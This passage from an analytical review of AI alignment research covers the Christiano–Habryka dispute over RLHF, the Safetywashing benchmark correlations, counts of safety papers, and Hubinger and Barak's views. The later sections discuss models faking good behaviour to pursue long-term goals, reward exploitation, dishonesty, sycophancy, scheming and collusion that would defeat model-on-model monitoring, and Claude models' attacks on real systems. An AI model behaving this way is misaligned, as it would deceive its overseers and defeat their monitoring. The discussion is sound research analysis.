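| Effect of the extra money | Similar to other AI investment | Perhaps 3 to 5 times as great per dollar, because more of it goes directly towards AGI |
| Other effects | Public surprise would have come soon anyway | A small chance that ChatGPT greatly intensified the race |
| RLHF's share of ChatGPT's impact | Small | At least half |

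Christiano guessed that a 2% to 5% increase in total investment might bring AGI forward by one to two weeks. Multiplying this by Habryka's factor of 3 to 5 gives 3 to 10 weeks, and the chance of a much more intense race accounts for the rest of Habryka's estimate. So they disagreed more about the effect of the money than about the amount.

Both estimates are of the effect of releasing ChatGPT, not of inventing RLHF. If RLHF caused half of that effect, Habryka's range becomes 4 to 8 weeks. Christiano's figure for RLHF would be well below his 1 to 4 weeks. He separately guessed that all his work on RLHF and early language models at OpenAI had brought powerful AI forward by a few days.

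Habryka later cited Microsoft's Bing chatbot, known as Sydney, as evidence that companies needed RLHF. He thought Sydney behaved too badly to be a viable product and that Microsoft had trained it with the next best method. His belief about the training came from another commenter's guess, which weakens the comparison.

He also accused RLHF researchers of contradicting themselves. They had told him that their work mattered because it might not happen without them, but now they said that others would have done it anyway. Christiano answered that he had always expected someone to develop RLHF eventually. But if others would soon have developed it, his work did less harm and also brought less of the benefit he claimed for it.

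Neither man's estimate can be checked, because nobody can observe a world without ChatGPT. Their exchange still shows how work can succeed under the intent definition and yet leave less time for the hard problem. Christiano accepted a version of this. He thought the best argument that safety researchers had done harm was that they had helped train language models at all, not that they had developed RLHF.

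### Safetywashing

Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, tried to replace such arguments with measurement. They use the title word for presenting an improvement in general ability as an improvement in safety. To find out which safety benchmarks allow this, they followed three steps:

1. They collected the scores of 26 chat models on a dozen tests of general ability, such as mathematics and common sense.
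2. They combined each model's scores into one capabilities score, using the weighted average that best captured the differences between models. It accounted for about 71% of the variation.
3. They ranked the models by this score and by each safety benchmark, and calculated how closely the two rankings agreed.

Identical rankings give a correlation of 100%, and opposite rankings give −100%. If two rankings of five models differ only in the order of the last two, the correlation is 90%. Ren and colleagues counted anything below 40% as low. They reversed some scales so that a higher score always meant a safer model.

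| Benchmark | Intended to measure | Correlation with capabilities |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Scalable oversight | 88.8% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Alignment with human preferences | 78.7% |
| GPQA | Scalable oversight | 77.7% |
| GCG attacks | Resistance to automated jailbreaks | −28.4% |
| Sycophancy | Not repeating the user's preferred answer | −66.8% |

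"Safetywashing" found that about half of the benchmarks it examined mostly tracked general ability. A developer could raise its MT-Bench score by training a larger model, then describe the result as better alignment. An instruction-following update supported only by this kind of benchmark is therefore weak evidence of safety progress. Sycophancy, by contrast, got worse as models became more capable, so a developer could not expect to fix it by making a model larger.

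The results are harder to apply to debate. Ren and colleagues complain that researchers have come to use "scalable oversight" for methods that simply improve mathematics scores, and the same complaint could be made about an experiment that reports better scores. But Ren and colleagues computed their correlations across different models, while Kenton and colleagues began every run with the same model and judge, so a more capable starting model cannot explain the difference between their runs.

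Ren and colleagues recognize this distinction for the Brier score, which measures how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy. It is a fair way to compare two methods on one model, but differences between models mostly reflect their accuracy. They still prefer benchmarks that separate safety from ability by design, because researchers often ignore rules about how to use a benchmark.

Ren and colleagues left out interpretability because it had no well-established benchmarks, so their method cannot classify a paper on superposition. It also cannot test for failures that no current model shows. They call alignment theory counterproductive as a guide to research because its verbal arguments were poor predictors of the correlations. Their evidence is a reason to distrust such arguments about existing benchmarks, but researchers still have to reason about failures they cannot yet measure.

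The study also suggests that some of the confusion is sociological. People tend to label work as safety research by default when it comes from a safety team or a well-known safety researcher. The same paper by different authors might pass as ordinary capabilities work.

### How researchers divide their effort

Counts of alignment research depend heavily on how alignment is defined. In *Whose Safety?*, Silva (2026) used language models to classify the titles and abstracts of 69,290 papers from ten conferences between 2020 and 2025. The share of safety papers rose from 0.5% to 6.4% over that period, and there were 2,182 of them in all.

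| Main subject | Papers | Share of safety papers |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | 761 | 34.9% |
| Red-teaming (attacking models to find their weaknesses) | 422 | 19.3% |
| Alignment training | 398 | 18.2% |
| Scalable oversight | 113 | 5.2% |
| Scheming and deception | 14 | 0.6% |

Under Silva's rules, interpretability counts as safety research if it gives general insight into how models reason, even if it studies toy models. A conference paper on superposition would count. A narrower rule would shrink the largest category, possibly by a lot.

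In *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025), Roytburg and Miller used a broader definition of safety research that included the robustness of ordinary machine learning systems. When Silva compared the two classifications, only 27% of the papers Roytburg and Miller had counted as safety research qualified under the stricter rules.

Interpretability leads in conference papers, but more people work on adjusting models. Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025) estimates that the equivalent of more than 500 full-time staff work on "iterative alignment", which means adjusting models by optimizing their outputs and includes the work of most companies' post-training teams. It estimates 100 to 200 for reverse engineering networks and 20 to 40 for extracting latent knowledge. These figures are rough, since the reviewers spent only about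 two hours on each entry.

*AI safety field growth analysis 2025* (2025) estimates that about 600 people work in technical AI safety, barely more than Arb Research's estimate for iterative alignment alone. It counts 15 at OpenAI. According to Leike, more than 100 people there were probably working on RLHF as early as 2023, so the analysis evidently excludes most of them. An academic researcher objected that the analysis measures employment at known safety organizations and misses many people who do safety research elsewhere, and its author agreed.

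It is also unclear whether research on sycophancy counts as alignment work. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025), which covers work up to March 2025, found that companies concentrated their safety research on alignment and on testing and evaluation. Its classification put several papers on sycophancy and persuasion under alignment and other headings, so its researchers had to list them separately.

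All three definitions leave out another kind of misalignment that Jha and colleagues describe, in which the use of an AI system worsens harmful social trends such as discrimination. Silva's main purpose was to examine this omission. Only 11% of the safety papers mentioned harm to people or social groups, compared with 78% of papers on AI ethics, and no safety paper named Black communities. Part of this gap arises because Silva's rules usually classify work on social bias as ethics. But a paper could mention who might be harmed and still count as safety under those rules.

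### Hubinger and Barak

Evan Hubinger of Anthropic and Boaz Barak of OpenAI both think current models are fairly well aligned or improving, but both are worried. They differ about what remains to be done.

In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, an essay from late 2025, Hubinger uses the hard-problem definition. He would expect developers to succeed if alignment only required training away bad behavior they can easily detect. He compares that task to building a steam engine, but thinks the real problem may be closer to the Apollo program. Fixing sycophancy belongs in the steam-engine category.

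He thinks developers have met only easy versions of the hard problem. People can still understand what a model has done by reading a transcript, and models that behaved badly in experiments often wrote down their bad reasoning. He is most worried about training models to pursue goals in the world over long periods, as an AI chief executive would. Such training could reward gathering money and influence, and a model with its own long-term goals would have a reason to fake good behavior. In early 2024, he put the chance of a catastrophic problem from this source at 20% to 25%.

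The later attacks by Claude models on real computer systems are not clear examples of this threat, because Anthropic analyzed four incidents and found no sign that the models were pursuing their own goals.

Barak mainly uses the measurement definition in *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (March 2026). He writes that more capable models are also better aligned on several measures, including how well they follow their developers' written specifications. But he thinks alignment is not improving fast enough to keep up with the growing stakes, because models are still dishonest, exploit their rewards and are vulnerable to adversarial attacks. He wants ways to turn more computing power into better honesty, monitoring and obedience to people's intentions through many rounds of experiments, and doesn't think one clever idea is missing. The graphs are "fake" because they show his intuitions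 rather than data, so the essay explains the measurement view but gives less support for it.

Hubinger and Barak seem to disagree about whether models have already outgrown human oversight. Hubinger says people can still review what models do. Barak says models have arguably passed the point where human supervision is reliable and can keep up, yet alignment has continued to improve. But Hubinger may be thinking of how hard a single transcript is to understand, and Barak of how many transcripts there are. If so, the continued improvement shows that models can take over a large volume of checking that people could have done, but not that they can check work no person could understand.

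The definition also affects what researchers choose to work on. Adrià Garriga-Alonso, formerly of Redwood Research, told Transformer for its article *No, alignment isn't solved* that he had left his AI safety job because there was "no point" in more speculative alignment work. He expects developers to keep learning from failures they can survive. Ryan Greenblatt, Redwood's chief scientist, told Transformer that oversight methods had worked better than he expected, but that much would start to break down once models far exceeded human ability.

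Barak and Hubinger both reject the idea that people can leave the rest of alignment to AI. Hubinger wants models to do most of the research eventually, but says people must work on the hard problems themselves to know what to automate and whether the automation is working. Barak says developers cannot wait, because they will keep using AI for more important tasks in the meantime. His own approach depends on the fact that developers have seen little scheming or collusion so far, which lets them use models to monitor other models. If models began to scheme, he writes, even measuring their alignment would be hard, and better scores would no longer be good evidence of progress.
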